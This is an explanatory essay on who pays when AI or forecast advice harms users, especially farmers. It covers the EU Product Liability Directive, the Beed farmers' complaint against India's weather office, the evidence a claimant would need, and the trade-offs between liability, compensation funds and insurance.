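Some compensation claims will soon be easier to make in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products first put on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

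Several provisions help people who cannot inspect the software. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, the court can make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The court must then presume it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company cannot use small print to exclude its liability. However, the court can consider how the company presented the product, and may reduce the payment if the user was at fault. A company that controls its software remains liable for defects caused by updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, so it has a reason to correct known mistakes.

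The limits on compensation in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) matter more to farmers and shopkeepers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a farmer who sells her whole crop probably can't claim for it. A farmer whose family eats part of the crop has a better case, because the preamble extends protection to property with mixed uses. The preamble also excludes purely financial losses, so a shopkeeper who loses profit after following a chatbot's pricing advice would get nothing under these rules, while a patient injured by a wrong dose might get compensation.

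Even the patient faces a difficulty, because the preamble treats AI systems, but not information, as products. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the old directive in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) and ruled that wrong health advice in a printed newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The columnist had told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours, according to Courthouse News. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information, and the patient could reply that faulty software produced it. Her argument seems stronger for an app that calculates a dose than for a text message written by an official, but courts have yet to settle the question under the new rules.

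EU countries also have to write the directive into national law. Germany did so in October 2026, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

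### Farmers against the weather office

In 2017 farmers from Anandgaon, a village in the Beed district of Maharashtra, filed a police complaint against the India Meteorological Department. They had sown their crops after the department forecast good rain, but the rain did not come. NDTV reported that they accused officials of colluding with seed and pesticide manufacturers to inflate the forecast.

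Collusion is much harder to prove than a mistake, and it was not clear that the forecast had been wrong. Sharma (2017) points out in *Weatherman can't go to jail because the farmer complains* that rainfall in the wider region had so far been normal, as predicted, although the village may have had none. No model at the time could make a long-range forecast for a single district, let alone a village. The farmers had used a regional forecast for a local decision, probably because they had nothing better.

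The Lok Sabha's *Monsoon Prediction* (2017) records that when members of parliament asked whether the government had received or investigated complaints of such collusion, the minister answered, "Does not arise". Farmers in nearby Parbhani filed a similar complaint the next year, according to NDTV. In another dry season, farmers from Beed met department officials in Pune and demanded that the officials take responsibility for the losses. NDTV's report of that meeting mentions no compensation.

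### What a farmer would have to prove

Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong weedkiller and a farmer loses her crop. If she sells everything she grows, she would probably have to rely on national contract or negligence law, even in the EU. That law differs between countries, but the five points in Moffatt's case are a useful guide to the evidence she should keep.

| What she has to prove | Records that would help |
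|---|---|
| **The service owed her a duty of care** | Her registration or receipt, and the service's description of what it offers |
| **The advice was wrong** | The whole conversation, with its date, and the product's label |
| **The service was careless** | Earlier complaints and safety tests, which the company usually holds |
| **She reasonably relied on it** | Her question, showing that she named the crop, and any warning on the screen |
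| **The advice caused her loss** | The spray receipt, leftover product, dated photographs, an agronomist's report, an unsprayed strip and past sales records |

The unsprayed strip may be the most valuable of these, because it shows what the crop would have looked like without the spray. She should save the conversation right away because she may lose access to it. If the advice came by phone, she should write down what she heard and when.

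She also has to choose whom to claim against. The chatbot's maker is the obvious target, but a ministry or company may have offered the chatbot under its own name, and an extension officer may have approved the answer. The shop could share responsibility if she told the seller what she was growing. Each of them may blame another, or blame her if she ignored the label.

If an advised fertilizer dose reduced a farmer's harvest by 4%, she would have almost no legal case, because she could not prove that the dose had caused the loss. Liability therefore works best for sudden, obvious damage and does little about the small losses that advice can cause year after year.

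### When liability takes good advice away

Making services pay for their mistakes could also hurt the users it is meant to protect. Suppose a free service's correct farming advice earns the average user $60 a year, and its rare errors cost her $40. The service leaves her $20 better off. But a provider that must pay for every error loses $40 per user and receives none of the $60, so it will probably close or stop answering farm questions.

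Its users may have no better source of advice. Of the 36 Ghanaian farmers, 24 had previously bought sprays from a local shop without advice, although 19 had also travelled to find an extension officer. Compulsory review could have the same effect as liability if a shortage of reviewers delayed answers until after the pest had eaten the crop.

This argument is strong against reviewing every message or making free services pay for every wrong answer, but weaker against reviewing the few kinds of advice that can ruin someone. The World Bank reports that combining AI with human advice cuts the cost of extension from around $5 per farmer a year to under $1, so a service can keep people involved and still be affordable. The law could also make providers liable only for carelessness within their control, such as sending pesticide doses unreviewed or failing to warn users about an error they had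 already found.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A compensation fund could pay harmed users without making them prove that anyone was careless. In the earlier example of a million users, 300,000 follow the advice and an average of 3,000 are harmed. If each harmed user loses $100, the fund needs an average of $300,000, or 30 cents per user, plus administrative costs. Governments, donors or the services themselves could pay this, so free advice could continue.

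The new EU directive allows but does not require countries to use or create schemes, preferably funded without public money, that pay people who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable or the company is insolvent. A scheme for defective products would not automatically cover losses to a commercial crop.

Shared errors would strain a compensation fund most. If all 300,000 followers received the same wrong advice, their claims would total $30 million at once, 100 times the average, so the fund would need large reserves or backing from an insurer. Services could also become careless if others paid for their mistakes. Charging each service according to its error record would reduce this problem, but someone would have to audit the advice, because users don't file claims for harm they never notice.

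Farmers seeking compensation for bad advice would have to show that it caused their loss, unless insurance covered the loss itself. Insurance against late rain, like the policies offered to some farmers in the Telangana trial, pays when the monsoon is late, whatever the forecast was. The farmers in Beed would not have had to prove collusion, or even a mistake, to collect on a policy that paid when too little rain fell in their village. But rainfall insurance pays nothing to a farmer who kills her crop with the wrong weedkiller in a year of good rain.
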